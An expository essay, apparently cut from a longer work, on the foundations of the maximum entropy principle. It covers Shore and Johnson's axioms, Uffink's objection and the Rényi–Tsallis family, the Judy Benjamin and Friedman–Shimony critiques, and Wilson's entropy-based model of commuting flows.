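(m ∘ I)|S = (m|S) ∘ I_S

Suppose one survey gives the average number of cars among households with a garden, and another gives the average among households without one. A rule breaks the axiom if correcting the second average changes the estimates for households with a garden.

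System independence concerns two systems, such as two dice, where each piece of information is about only one of them:

(m₁m₂) ∘ (I₁ and I₂) = (m₁ ∘ I₁)(m₂ ∘ I₂)

Minimising the sum of the squared probabilities violates this axiom. In the café where 60% of customers order coffee and 70% order cake, the sum is lowest when 40% order both, but multiplying 60% by 70% gives 42%.

### How the logarithm appears

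For a finite list of outcomes with equal starting weights, subset independence implies that the trade-off between two outcomes can't depend on the probabilities of the others. The quantity to maximise must then be a sum of terms that each depend on one outcome's probability, or an increasing function of such a sum. Relabelling the outcomes is a change of coordinates, so every term must use the same function g, which makes the sum Σ g(pᵢ).

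System independence determines g. Take two dice, and suppose we know the average of some quantity a for the first and of b for the second. Lagrange's method gives, for each pair of faces,

g′(pᵢⱼ) = λ₀ + λ₁aᵢ + λ₂bⱼ

Now compare faces i and k of the first die while the second die shows j. The difference g′(pᵢⱼ) − g′(pₖⱼ) is λ₁(aᵢ − aₖ), whatever j is. The axiom says that pᵢⱼ = uᵢvⱼ, where u and v are the separate answers for the two dice, so g′(uᵢv) − g′(uₖv) must not depend on v. A logarithm has this property, because log(uᵢv) − log(uₖv) = log uᵢ − log uₖ, and no other continuous function does, apart from multiples of it with a constant added. So g′(x) = A log x + B, and integrating gives

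g(x) = A x log x + (B − A)x

The probabilities add up to 1, so the second term only adds a constant. A must be negative for the sum to have a maximum, which leaves Shannon's entropy. With unequal or continuous starting weights, invariance introduces the ratio p/m, and the same reasoning leads to relative entropy. Shore and Johnson published a correction to the article in 1983 but kept the claim of uniqueness.

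### Uffink's objection

In words, the axiom of system independence requires only that we get the same answer whether we treat independent information about independent systems separately or together. The formula also requires the joint answer to be a product whenever the starting distribution is a product and no information links the systems. This is a stronger assumption, because having no information about a link between two systems is not the same as knowing that there is none. Uffink argued in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* (1995) that the uniqueness proofs are either flawed or depend on unreasonably strong assumptions. He found that without the stronger assumption, the axioms allow a whole family of rules.

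Each member of the family has a positive parameter, here called α. One version of the quantity to maximise is named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi and another after the physicist Constantino Tsallis:

Rényi: log(Σ pᵢ^α) / (1 − α)

Tsallis: (1 − Σ pᵢ^α) / (α − 1)

For the same α, one is an increasing function of the other, so both pick the same distribution. As α approaches 1, both converge to Shannon's entropy. At α = 2, maximising either means minimising the sum of the squared probabilities, which gave 40% for the café. *q-Exponential Random Graphs* (2026), which applies the family to networks, repeats Uffink's criticism that Shore and Johnson factorised the joint distribution without justification.

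The correlations that these other rules produce look arbitrary in the café example. If a share r of customers order coffee and a share c order cake, the rule with α = 2 puts the share ordering both at rc − (r − ½)(c − ½), as long as no cell reaches zero. If 60% order coffee and the share ordering cake falls from 70% to 30%, the estimate for both becomes 20%, whereas independence gives 18%. Under this rule, coffee drinkers are estimated to be less likely than other customers to order cake when 70% of customers order it, and more likely when 30% do, even though nobody has observed how many customers order both.

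Statisticians and physicists have continued this dispute. Korbel recounts an exchange that began in 2013, when Steve Pressé and colleagues argued that entropies like Tsallis's introduce biases the data don't warrant. Tsallis replied that the axioms, read that way, don't suit strongly correlated systems. The café example supports Pressé, at least when only the totals are known. Someone who knows of a correlation can add it as a constraint.

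### What the weaker axiom allows

Korbel states the weaker axiom as a requirement on marginals, that inferring the joint distribution and then taking one system's marginal should give the same result as inferring that system's distribution alone. Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, present Uffink's result as a theorem that the entropy for every positive α satisfies Shore and Johnson's axioms. In their version, Shannon's entropy is the only candidate if we add an axiom of "strong system independence", which makes the joint distribution a product of its marginals.

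But most members of the family fail the version about marginals. If a town has 760 households and 280 cars, and again no household owns more than two, then treating the town alone with α = 1.5 gives about 207 one-car households. If we add a biased coin that lands heads 14 times in 19 and has nothing to do with cars, and infer the joint distribution of cars and coin, the estimate falls to 200.

| Households with | Town alone | Town and coin together |
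|---|---|---|
| No car | 516.5 | 520 |
| One car | 207 | 200 |
| Two cars | 36.5 | 40 |

With Shannon's entropy the two columns would agree. Oikonomou and Bagci (2019), in *Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data*, argued that Rényi's entropy violates both system independence and subset independence. In reply, *Comment on "Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data"* (2019) found no violation of the axioms. The coin example suggests that Oikonomou and Bagci were right about system independence, if the axiom is about marginals. The reply seems right about subset independence, because changing a subset's total probability multiplies all its terms in Σ pᵢ^α by the same factor and leaves the best split within it unchanged.

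The whole family does pass if independence is part of the information. Caticha and Giffin (2006), in *Updating Probabilities*, distinguish systems that we believe to be independent from systems that we know to be independent. In the first case, our starting distribution is a product, nothing we learn speaks against it, and the rule itself has to preserve the independence. That requirement yields the logarithm. In the second case we search only among products, and for a product

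Σ (uᵢvⱼ)^α = (Σ uᵢ^α)(Σ vⱼ^α)

We can then optimise each factor separately, for any α. The coin no longer affects the town.

Caticha and Giffin adopt this second, weaker axiom and still arrive at Shannon's entropy. They argue that α must belong to the system and not to the person reasoning, since people with the same information should agree. Suppose a system here has α₁ and another in a distant galaxy has α₂. Treating them jointly requires a single α, and this agrees with the separate treatments only if α₁ = α₂. Every system on Earth is independent of something far away, so all must share one value. They take that value from experience, because statistical mechanics works with α = 1.

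That is a good reason to prefer one rule for everything, if such a rule exists. But someone who thinks that different systems need different values can decline to treat them jointly. The last step relies on the record of physics near thermal equilibrium, which falls short of showing that any other choice is inconsistent and is weak evidence about economies.

### Strongly correlated systems

Jizba and Korbel think Shannon's entropy is the wrong choice for some physical systems. They point out that when independent systems combine, their numbers of accessible states multiply, so the total grows exponentially with size. In strongly correlated systems, the number of states often grows more slowly or more quickly. One of their examples is the sideways momentum of particles produced in high-energy proton collisions, for which the best fits have α between 1.05 and 1.10. However, they attribute the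 pattern to temperatures that vary from one collision to the next. Averaging ordinary exponential distributions over those temperatures gives the observed shape, so the fit doesn't require a new entropy.

Their other example is a pair of two-state quantum particles, about which we know only the average b of a certain joint measurement. Such a pair may be entangled, meaning that its state can't be described as a mixture of separate states of the two particles. In the states considered here, that happens when one of four probabilities exceeds one half. If b is 0.45, Shannon's rule makes the largest probability 0.526, which implies entanglement, although an unentangled state also has that average. With α = 2 the largest is 0.475, so it doesn't imply entanglement. Jizba and Korbel assume that a sound method shouldn't infer entanglement unless the data require it. That is sensible in quantum communication,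 where one might wrongly rely on entanglement as a resource, but it isn't one of Shore and Johnson's requirements.

In *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, Ferro, Pos and Somazzi (2025) draw on the argument about growth to recommend that ecologists and economists use the wider family when strong system independence fails. This moves between the claim that a MaxEnt distribution describes a system and the claim that it is the best estimate from the available evidence. If species or firms are correlated, a product distribution describes them wrongly. It may still be the best estimate for someone who has no evidence of which way the correlation goes, and α doesn't supply that evidence.

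Somazzi and Garlaschelli, in *Learn your entropy from informative data* (2025), propose estimating α from data, and add an axiom that a uniform distribution should give no information about its value. Only Rényi entropy satisfies this axiom. Since Rényi and Tsallis entropies give the same MaxEnt distribution for any given α, the axiom doesn't change the prediction when α is known, but it does make estimating α consistent with maximum likelihood. An estimated α is an extra fitted parameter, so model comparisons should penalise it as they would an extra constraint.

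Going back to axioms for entropy as a measure of information doesn't settle the matter. *When Shannon and Khinchin meet Shore and Johnson* (2019) shows that those axioms, once relaxed in the corresponding way, lead to the same family.

*Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference* (Trésor, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) is the latest attempt to restore uniqueness, and it doesn't mention independent systems. Its example is estimating how many people are in each room of a building. Information about one floor shouldn't affect the estimates for another floor unless something connects them, and information about floor totals should give the same floor estimates whether or not we also list the rooms. These requirements leave a very broad class of measures. The class narrows to the Rényi and Tsallis family if we also require that, when we have separate information about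 how a floor's people divide between its rooms, the floor's total doesn't affect that division.

A last requirement leaves only relative entropy. Suppose each person pays a fixed rent that depends on the room. We may know a floor's total rent and, separately, how that rent divides between its rooms. The requirement is that correcting the total shouldn't change the inferred division, for any positive rents. Trésor and colleagues conclude that this requirement closes the gap Uffink found, because none of Shore and Johnson's axioms constrains such reweighting.

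This argument is cleaner than the original, which assumes a product although the stated axiom mentions only consistency. But it relies on the rent requirement in place of strong system independence, and someone content with another α could reject that requirement in the same way. The case for Shannon's entropy seems strong for someone who wants one rule for all problems and doesn't want it to introduce unsupported correlations, but Shore and Johnson claimed more than that.

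### Preparing for the worst case

*Why maximize entropy?* calls the attitude behind the principle conservative: "we don't want to jump to any conclusions". The mathematician Flemming Topsøe made this idea precise in 1979 by treating inference as a game, and Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid developed it much further in 2004.

A forecaster announces probabilities q. An opponent, usually called Nature, then picks any true distribution p that satisfies the constraints. When outcome i occurs, the forecaster loses −log qᵢ, which is large if the forecaster gave that outcome a low probability. The expected loss is −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, and the forecaster wants to minimize the largest expected loss that Nature can cause.

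The solution is the MaxEnt distribution p*. Strimmer's proof relied on the fact that −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ* equals H(p*) for every p that satisfies the constraints, so announcing p* costs H(p*) whatever Nature does. If the forecaster announces some other q, Nature can choose p* itself, and the expected loss becomes

−Σ pᵢ* log qᵢ = H(p*) + D(p*‖q)

where D is relative entropy. This is greater than H(p*) unless q and p* are the same.

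With two outcomes, an average would determine both probabilities, so suppose we know only that the chance of rain tomorrow is between 60% and 90%. Entropy is highest at the end of the range nearest to 50%, so the MaxEnt probability is 60%. The losses below are in bits.

| Forecast | Expected loss if the chance is 60% | Expected loss if it is 90% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
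| 60% | 0.971 | 0.795 | 0.971 |
| 75% | 1.049 | 0.574 | 1.049 |
| 90% | 1.420 | 0.469 | 1.420 |

A forecast of 60% has the smallest worst-case expected loss. But if the chance of rain is really 90%, it loses much more than a forecast of 75%. Most weather services would probably prefer the 75%, because the chance of rain isn't chosen to maximize their loss. The guarantee also depends on the range being right. If the true chance were 40%, the expected loss from the 60% forecast would be 1.088 bits, more than the supposed maximum.

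### Other ways of keeping score

Nothing so far explains why the loss should be logarithmic. If the forecaster is scored by squared error instead, the answer for tomorrow's rain is still 60%. If the forecaster only has to guess rain or no rain, and is penalized for a wrong guess, the best policy is to say "rain" every time, which has at most a 40% chance of being wrong.

Squared error does make a difference when there are more than two outcomes. Grünwald and Dawid showed that each way of keeping score has its own generalised entropy, and for squared error this is the Tsallis entropy with α = 2. For the Brandeis die, whose throws averaged 4.5, the cautious forecast is then a straight line:

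| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic loss | 5.4% | 7.9% | 11.4% | 16.5% | 24.0% | 34.7% |
| Squared error | 2.4% | 8.1% | 13.8% | 19.5% | 25.2% | 31.0% |

If the average were above about 4.67, the squared-error forecast would assign zero probability to rolling a one. A forecaster scored by logarithmic loss would never do that, since the loss would be infinite if a one came up. Uffink's family therefore appears again with a clearer meaning, because α = 2 is the right choice for a forecaster whose loss is the squared error.

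Sakthivadivel (2025), in *The Relation of Bias with Risk in Empirically Constrained Inferences*, shows that MaxEnt minimises expected loss in the limit of infinitely many samples if and only if relative entropy measures the error in the predicted distribution. Sakthivadivel adds that Shore and Johnson's axioms single out this measure, but Uffink disputed that claim.

Objective Bayesians hold that our degrees of belief should be probabilities, should agree with our evidence of physical probabilities, and should otherwise favour no basic possibility over another more than necessary. Philosophers have usually defended these three norms separately. Williamson and Landes (2013), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, derive all three from the single aim of minimising worst-case expected loss. Someone whose degrees of belief violate any of the norms faces a larger worst-case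 expected loss than necessary.

They use logarithmic loss as the default for someone who doesn't yet know what the beliefs will be used for, partly because they think losses on unrelated matters should add up. If we believe two unrelated propositions to degrees x and y, and their conjunction to degree xy, the loss on the conjunction should be the sum of the two separate losses, which leads to the logarithm. Uffink questioned a similar assumption, but this one is easier to accept because it applies only to beliefs that already treat the matters as unrelated. Their aim also leaves some choice among generalised entropies. They suggest that the answer shouldn't depend on the language used to express the possibilities, which favours the standard entropy.

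Someone who knew only the average of the 20,000 throws of Wolf's die, and announced the MaxEnt probabilities, would have had exactly the guaranteed loss per throw. That loss was only 0.0017 nats lower than the loss from assuming the die was fair. Knowing the combined share of threes and fours as well would have reduced it by a further 0.0049 nats.

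## Judy Benjamin and the conflict with Bayesian updating

Two arguments, published in 1971 and 1981, suggest that minimising relative entropy conflicts with conditioning, the standard Bayesian way to revise an opinion. On learning that an event has occurred, we condition by dropping every possibility that the event excludes and scaling up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. Minimising relative entropy from the old opinion gives the same result. It also works for information that conditioning can't handle directly, such as an average or the odds between two possibilities, so it looks like a natural extension of Bayes.

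### The soldier and the radio message

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (1981) takes its example from the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin, a soldier in the Blue Army, gets lost during war games. The terrain has a Blue half and a Red half, each with a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area. Judy thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four areas. She radios her headquarters and describes her movements. The duty officer can't tell whether she has strayed into Red territory, but says that if she has, the probability is 3/4 that she is in Red's Headquarters Company area. Then the radio fails. The problem is what probability Judy should now assign to being in Blue territory.

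Most people say one half, as before, because the officer spoke only about where she would be within Red. Grove and Halpern (2013), in *Probability Update*, report that seminar and conference audiences overwhelmingly gave this answer in van Fraassen's informal surveys.

Minimising relative entropy gives a different answer. If r is the new probability of Red, the relative entropy from Judy's starting opinion is

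D = r log(r/½) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/½) + r × [¾ log(¾/½) + ¼ log(¼/½)]

The first two terms measure the shift between Red and Blue. The bracket equals 0.131 nats and measures how far the officer's odds depart from Judy's even split within Red. It is multiplied by r. Setting the derivative to zero gives log(r/(1 − r)) = −0.131, so Red is 0.877 times as probable as Blue, and r is 0.467.

| | Before the message | Minimum relative entropy | Blue unchanged |
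|---|---|---|---|
| Red, Second Company | 0.2500 | 0.1168 | 0.1250 |
| Red, Headquarters Company | 0.2500 | 0.3505 | 0.3750 |
| Blue | 0.5000 | 0.5327 | 0.5000 |
| Relative entropy in nats | 0 | 0.0633 | 0.0654 |

Judy has to revise her probabilities within Red, and the total change, measured by relative entropy, is smaller if she also lowers the probability that she is in Red. The reduction is only 0.002 nats, but the rule selects the minimum however small the reduction. The bracket is positive for any odds except even ones, so every message of this kind that gives uneven odds raises the probability of Blue. Odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the Second Company area would also raise it to 0.533. A probability of 7/8 for the Headquarters Company area raises it to 0.58, and as the officer's stated probability approaches 1, the probability of Blue approaches 2/3. Van Fraassen suggested that this was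 wishful thinking, since Judy became more confident that she was in friendly territory as she learned that, if she was in Red, she was more likely to be near the enemy's headquarters.

The effect also occurs with numbers other than Judy's. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld proved in 1986 that minimising relative entropy lowers the combined probability of two mutually exclusive events whenever new information changes the odds between them.

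This change is odd because Judy can predict it. Suppose she knows that the officer will give odds of 3 to 1, but not which way. Either message will raise her probability of Blue from 0.5 to 0.533, so she seems to have no reason to wait for the message before changing it. Under conditioning, the present probability of Blue is always the average of the values it might take after the message, weighted by how likely each message is. If Judy stays at 0.5 until she hears the officer, she would think 50 a fair price for a ticket that pays 100 if she is in Blue territory. She would then be willing to sell the ticket for 50 before the message and buy it back for 53 afterwards, losing 3 wherever she was.

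### Friedman and Shimony's argument

Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony had found the same fault in MaxEnt ten years earlier. Their example was the energy of a physical system, but a three-faced die marked 1, 2 and 3 is a simpler one.

If we know nothing about a three-sided die, MaxEnt gives each face a probability of 1/3. Suppose we are about to learn its expected number of spots, and that we can assign probabilities to what we might learn. If the expected number turns out to be 2, as for a fair die, MaxEnt keeps the probability of a two at 1/3. Any other value lowers it, for example to 0.268 if the expected number is 1.5 or 2.5. But our present probability must be the average of those we might hold afterwards. That average can equal 1/3 only if we are already certain that the expected number is 2, which contradicts the assumption that we know nothing about the die.

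The general version is short. Let the n outcomes have values E₁, …, Eₙ, and let one of them, Eₖ, equal their plain average. MaxEnt gives this outcome the probability

pₖ = 1 / Σⱼ exp(λ(Eⱼ − Eₖ))

Since eˣ is at least 1 + x and the differences Eⱼ − Eₖ add up to zero, the sum is at least n. So pₖ is at most 1/n, and it equals 1/n only when λ is zero.

An ordinary die has no face with 3.5 spots, so this proof doesn't cover it. Shimony (1973), in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, extended the proof to such cases. For a given λ, the probability of an outcome with value E is exp(λE)/Z. Averaging this over the values λ might take gives a curve whose slope keeps rising with E, unless λ is certain to be zero. Such a curve can't have the same height at three different points, but here it must have height 1/n at every outcome, so with three or more outcomes λ must be certain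 to be zero. With a coin there is no conflict, because the average determines both probabilities.

Conditioning behaves differently, as van Enk's figures for an average of 3.5 showed. Neapolitan and Jiang (2014), in *A Note of Caution on Maximizing Entropy*, give a simpler case. Someone buys a three-sided die at a novelty shop, and a friend throws it many times and passes on only the average, which is 2. MaxEnt gives each face 1/3. Conditioning from an even spread of belief, as van Enk did, gives the two 1/2 and the other faces 1/4 each. The same calculation for other averages gives these probabilities of a two:

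| Reported average | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt | 0.147 | 0.268 | 0.323 | 0.333 |
| Conditioning | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.400 | 0.500 |

The results for averages above 2 mirror those for averages below 2. Under conditioning, some reports raise the probability of a two and others lower it, and these changes balance out at the original 1/3. Under MaxEnt, some reports lower the probability and none raise it, so the changes don't balance out.

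### The first replies

Tribus and Motroni (1972), in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, saw no inconsistency in MaxEnt giving the same distribution to someone who knows that the expected value is the plain average and to someone who has no reason to prefer any outcome. They claimed that the two statements "say the same thing".

Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, answered that this begs the question, because the statements are equivalent only for someone who already accepts MaxEnt. The first requires positive evidence, such as a long run of throws, and the second requires none. He added that the difficulty comes from how new information affects the middle outcome, not from the shared distribution. New information can lower that outcome's probability but can't raise it, which for a Bayesian means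 that the probability was too high to begin with.

D. Gage and David Hestenes replied that the uniform distribution already has a definite expected value, so our background knowledge does imply one. For the three-sided die it is 2. Friedman agreed that we now expect 2, but denied that we can be sure we will still expect it after seeing the evidence. If we could, no evidence would ever change an expected value.

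Gage and Hestenes also complained that Friedman and Shimony had described the new information loosely, and said it should be the proposition that the expected value is a specific number. Friedman thought this made the problem worse for Jaynes, since no finite amount of evidence can fix an expected value exactly. He tried letting the evidence fix only a range. MaxEnt then returns the uniform distribution if the range includes 2, and otherwise uses the end of the range nearest to 2. The conflict disappears only if we are certain that the range will include 2, in which case the new information never changes the distribution.

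The physicist Art Hobson defended the conclusion itself. He argued that if we know only that a die is a cube with one to six spots on its faces, we should be certain of a long-run average of 3.5, although such a prediction can turn out wrong if the data leave out something important. Shimony replied by asking where the die's centre of mass might be. If a displaced centre of mass favours the opposite face, as Hobson seemed to grant, then being certain of 3.5 means giving zero probability to the centre of mass lying in a large part of the die's volume. That is a strange opinion for someone who claims to know nothing about how the die was made, and Wolf's white die, which averaged 3.598, shows that it would be risky.

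Shimony also noticed that Hobson's proof treats the throws as independent because the data contain no information about a link between them. Uffink later raised the same objection to Shore and Johnson's axiom for independent systems.

Friedman and Shimony had the stronger argument in this exchange. Their critics mostly redescribed or accepted the conclusion instead of challenging the premise that learning an expected value is an event with its own probability.

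### Two kinds of ignorance

That premise is the one to challenge, because neither the officer's odds nor an expected value is an event in the original list of possibilities. Judy's list contains four areas, and "the probability is 3/4" isn't one of them or any combination of them. In *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities*, Caticha (2021) defines information by its relation to the beliefs of an ideally rational agent, and treats Bayes's rule and MaxEnt as special cases of a single method. On this view, a constraint restricts what we may now believe. We never gave it a probability beforehand, so there is nothing to average over.

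In *Entropic Inference*, Caticha had already used his four kinds of constraint to answer Friedman and Shimony. He argued that they had confused someone who knows nothing about the three-sided die with someone who knows that its mean matters, but not what the mean is. Only the second person has grounds for averaging the MaxEnt distributions over possible means. That average gives a two a probability below 1/3, as it should, because this person already knows something that counts against a two.

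Caticha supports this by relabelling the faces. If faces 1, 2 and 3 are given the values 2, 3 and 1, averaging over the unknown mean of those values makes face 1 the disfavoured face instead. A wholly ignorant person has no reason to choose either set of values, and so no reason to average over either mean.

This answers the charge that MaxEnt contradicts itself, but it doesn't help the buyer from the novelty shop. Suppose the friend has promised to phone tomorrow with the average. The buyer need only believe that the friend will report the average, not that it matters more than any other quantity. The buyer gives a two a probability of 1/3 today, and knows in advance that MaxEnt will lower it tomorrow unless the average is exactly 2. A defender can say that someone who expects a report should list the possible reports and condition on the one that comes. That seems right, but it limits MaxEnt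 to unexpected information, a narrower role than Jaynes intended.

### Dividing the map more finely

Someone who knows nothing still has to decide how to list the possibilities, as with the households that did or didn't own a car. Seidenfeld also showed in 1986 that MaxEnt can give different answers on different lists, even when the constraints hold on all of them. Suppose, for example, that Judy's map marks the two Red areas as before but divides Blue territory differently, and she gives every marked area the same starting weight.

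| Blue areas on the map | Blue before the message | Blue after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.363 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.533 |
| 6 | 0.750 | 0.774 |

The officer's message about Red is the same in each case, but the result depends far more on how the mapmaker divided Blue than on the message.

Minimising relative entropy from a fixed starting opinion avoids this. As van Fraassen explains, one can do the calculation on the coarsest list that expresses the constraint and keep the original proportions within each item. If Judy starts with a probability of one half for Blue, she ends at 0.533 however finely she divides the Blue area. Seidenfeld's point is therefore an objection to equal weights and a reason to use a considered reference measure. It doesn't explain Judy's puzzle, because she had a definite opinion from the start.

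### Why Blue might rise

The mathematician Peter Williams offered the first defence of the higher figure, in a letter that reached van Fraassen in time for a footnote. Suppose the officer had said that if Judy was in Red, she was certainly in the Headquarters Company area. This would tell her that she wasn't in Red's Second Company area. Conditioning would then rule out one of four equally likely areas and raise the probability of Blue to 2/3. If that probability stays at 1/2 whenever the officer is less than certain, it has to jump to 2/3 at certainty, whereas under minimum relative entropy it rises smoothly to 2/3. According to Grove and Halpern, van Fraassen came to regard this as a decisive refutation of the intuitive answer.

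Grove and Halpern reject the premise that Judy cannot condition on the officer's statement. They treat the statement as a fact about what headquarters believes. Judy can be uncertain about those beliefs too, so she can condition on the statement in a larger probability space that includes them. In their model, she treats every way headquarters might spread its probability over the four areas as equally likely, and assumes that headquarters would have announced its odds within Red whatever they were. She then learns nothing about the total probability of Red from the split within it, so the probability of Blue stays at one half.

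This model also weakens Williams's argument. Suppose headquarters was answering "If she is in Red, which part?" and replied that it was practically certain to be the Headquarters Company area. The probability of Blue stays at 1/2. Now suppose it was answering "How likely is she to be in Red's Second Company area?" and replied that the probability was practically zero. Blue's probability then rises to 2/3. Judy rules out the same area in both cases, so the right answer also depends on the question headquarters was answering. Bovens (2010), in *Judy Benjamin is a Sleeping Beauty*, connects this limiting case with the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which philosophers have long disagreed over whether a probability should be 1/2 or 1/3.

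In one version of the story, 0.533 is correct. Suppose 10,000 soldiers scatter at random, each equally likely to land in any of the four areas, and headquarters reports that exactly three quarters of those in Red were in the Headquarters Company area. Such a split is very unlikely under a random scatter, but less unlikely if fewer soldiers landed in Red. By the same conditional limit theorem that applied to the die, about 5,327 of the soldiers will have been in Blue, so one of them picked at random should give Blue a probability of 0.533. But an officer giving an opinion about one lost patrol isn't reporting an unlikely outcome of this kind.

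A second count divides the map into many small equal tiles and considers every set of tiles that might make up the region where Judy could be. It keeps only the sets with three times as many tiles in Red's Headquarters Company area as in its Second Company area. If these sets all count equally, Blue's share is about 0.551 on a fine grid, and it tends to 2/3 as the required ratio increases. Blue's share rises because the ratio excludes many of the sets with a lot of Red tiles but does not restrict the Blue tiles. On this reasoning, the intuitive answer assumes, without support from what Judy was told, that the odds within Red are independent of the probability of Red. The count supports a rise, but not the exact figure of 0.533, and it assumes that all the sets are equally likely.

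In *Entropy and Insufficient Reason*, Vasudevan (2020) sees Judy as being charitable to the officer, by assuming that the report leaves out nothing relevant, rather than as trying to stay as uncertain as possible. This makes the principle a way of interpreting testimony, and it identifies an assumption that Judy could examine. The assumption might be fair if the officer had prepared a full bulletin, but it is harder to make about someone whose radio has just gone dead.

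It is also unclear that charity leads to 0.533. McCutcheon (2019), in *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin*, analyses the example behind Vasudevan's view and adds another that favours a rival rule proposed by Igor Douven and Jan-Willem Romeijn. Their rule minimises relative entropy in the opposite direction, measuring how far the old distribution departs from the new one. For Judy, it leaves Blue at one half whatever odds the officer gives, short of certainty. But if the new information excludes a possibility, relative entropy in this direction is infinite for every candidate distribution, so the rule gives no direct answer in the one case where everyone agrees on conditioning.

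The information the officer left out can matter far more than the choice between these rules. Suppose Judy had reported seeing a radio mast, which is visible from 60% of Red's Headquarters Company area and 20% of its Second Company area. That alone gives odds of 3 to 1 that she is in the Headquarters Company area if she is in Red territory. The probability of Blue should fall to 1/3 if the mast is visible from 20% of Blue territory, but rise to 0.6 if it is visible from 60%. The officer could truthfully have sent the same message in either case.

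The dispute is about what Judy should do when she can't say why the officer chose those words, not about the arithmetic. Grove and Halpern would have her think harder about where the message came from. If she still can't find a suitable larger space, they suggest, she may not understand the message well enough to update on it at all. They also concede that such spaces are seldom unique, and that a "uniform" opinion about what headquarters believes depends on how one describes those beliefs. This is the problem of the reference measure again, so conditioning leaves Judy with the same choice that MaxEnt does. A defender of minimum relative entropy can fairly say that she has to decide which way to walk and that the rule gives her a definite answer from what she has, but whether that answer is good depends on facts about the officer that the rule doesn't use.

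## Filling in a table from its totals: journeys and interbank loans

Transport planners often know how many people leave each district for work and how many arrive in each, but not how many travel from one particular district to another. Bank regulators often know how much each bank has lent to other banks and borrowed from them, but not who lent to whom. Both have the row and column totals of a table and need its cells. Censuses and credit registers sometimes record the cells too, so researchers can check estimates against them.

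MaxEnt makes the rows and columns independent when the totals are the only constraints. That is a poor guess for commuters, who mostly work fairly near home, so the usual model of journeys also constrains the cost of travel.

### Wilson's model of journeys

Planners had long used a "gravity model", in which the number of trips between two places rises with the product of their sizes and falls with the distance between them. Its resemblance to Newton's law was only an analogy, but in 1966 the British urban modeller Alan Wilson realised that he could derive the model by maximising entropy. He published the derivation in 1967 and expanded it into a book, *Entropy in Urban and Regional Modelling* (1970). Wilson (2009) describes this early work as a direct application of statistical mechanics to transport in cities.

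Let Tᵢⱼ be the number of people who live in zone i and work in zone j, and cᵢⱼ the cost of that journey. Suppose we know the number of commuters Oᵢ leaving each zone, the number Dⱼ arriving in each, and the total cost C of all their journeys:

Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ = Oᵢ

Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ = Dⱼ

Σᵢⱼ cᵢⱼTᵢⱼ = C

The quantity to maximise is the same count as for the throws of a die. TU Delft's lecture slides *Trip distribution* give it as W = T!/∏Tᵢⱼ!, where T is the total number of commuters.

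By Stirling's approximation, the derivative of log W with respect to Tᵢⱼ is −log Tᵢⱼ when T is fixed. With a multiplier αᵢ for each origin, γⱼ for each destination and −β for the cost, the maximum satisfies

−log Tᵢⱼ + αᵢ + γⱼ − βcᵢⱼ = 0

Taking exponentials, and writing exp(αᵢ) as AᵢOᵢ and exp(γⱼ) as BⱼDⱼ, gives Wilson's model:

Tᵢⱼ = AᵢOᵢBⱼDⱼ exp(−βcᵢⱼ)

The first two constraints determine the balancing factors:

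Aᵢ = 1 / Σⱼ BⱼDⱼ exp(−βcᵢⱼ)

Bⱼ = 1 / Σᵢ AᵢOᵢ exp(−βcᵢⱼ)

The derivation replaces the analogy with a list of constraints, and how the number of trips falls with distance depends on which constraints are chosen. Fixing the total cost gives an exponential decline. Fixing the total of the logarithm of cost would give a power law, which is closer to Newton's law, and the principle doesn't determine which total to fix. Planners seldom know either total, so they usually choose β to fit a set of observed journeys. This is Caticha's case of knowing that a quantity matters without knowing its expected value.

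### Balancing a table by hand

Suppose a city has two districts. North has 500 resident workers and 600 jobs, and South has 400 resident workers and 300 jobs. Suppose the weight exp(−βc) is half as large for a journey between districts as for one within a district. We start with these weights, scale each row to its total, then each column to its total, and repeat.

| | North to North | North to South | South to North | South to South |
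|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Scale the rows | 333 | 167 | 133 | 267 |
| Scale the columns | 429 | 115 | 171 | 185 |
| Scale the rows | 394 | 106 | 193 | 207 |
| Scale the columns | 403 | 102 | 197 | 198 |
| Limit | 400 | 100 | 200 | 200 |

Each step multiplies a whole row or column by one number, so the ratio (400 × 200)/(100 × 200) stays at 4, as in the starting weights.

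If we had ignored the cost of travel, we would have multiplied the totals and estimated 333, 167, 267 and 133 commuters. If the last row of the table gives the true numbers, this cruder estimate still puts 85% of the commuters in the right cells. A balanced table may therefore score well mostly because of its totals.

A 2×2 table can't test Wilson's model, because its row and column totals leave only one cell free and the total cost of travel determines that cell. A table for n zones has n² cells and 2n independent constraints, which leaves three free cells for three zones and 9,800 for a hundred.

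### Tests against commuting data

Wilson's main rival is the radiation model, in which each worker takes the nearest job that is better than some expected standard. For a home town of population m and a destination of population n, with s other people living closer to home than the destination, the model gives the share of commuters as

mn / ((m + s)(m + n + s))

A destination of 5,000 people attracts a third of the commuters from a town of 10,000 if nobody else lives closer, and a tenth if 10,000 others do. Distance matters only through s, the number of other people who live closer, and the model has no parameter to fit.

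Early comparisons of the gravity and radiation models gave conflicting results. In *Systematic comparison of trip distribution laws and models*, Lenormand, Bassolas and Ramasco (2015) point out that these comparisons were unfair. The radiation models had fixed the number of commuters leaving each zone, while the gravity models had fixed either only the overall number of commuters or the numbers both leaving and entering each zone, which is a large advantage. They therefore tested each law at every level of constraint, using census data for six countries and for London and Paris. The zones ranged from London areas averaging 1.7 square kilometres to American counties averaging about 2,600.

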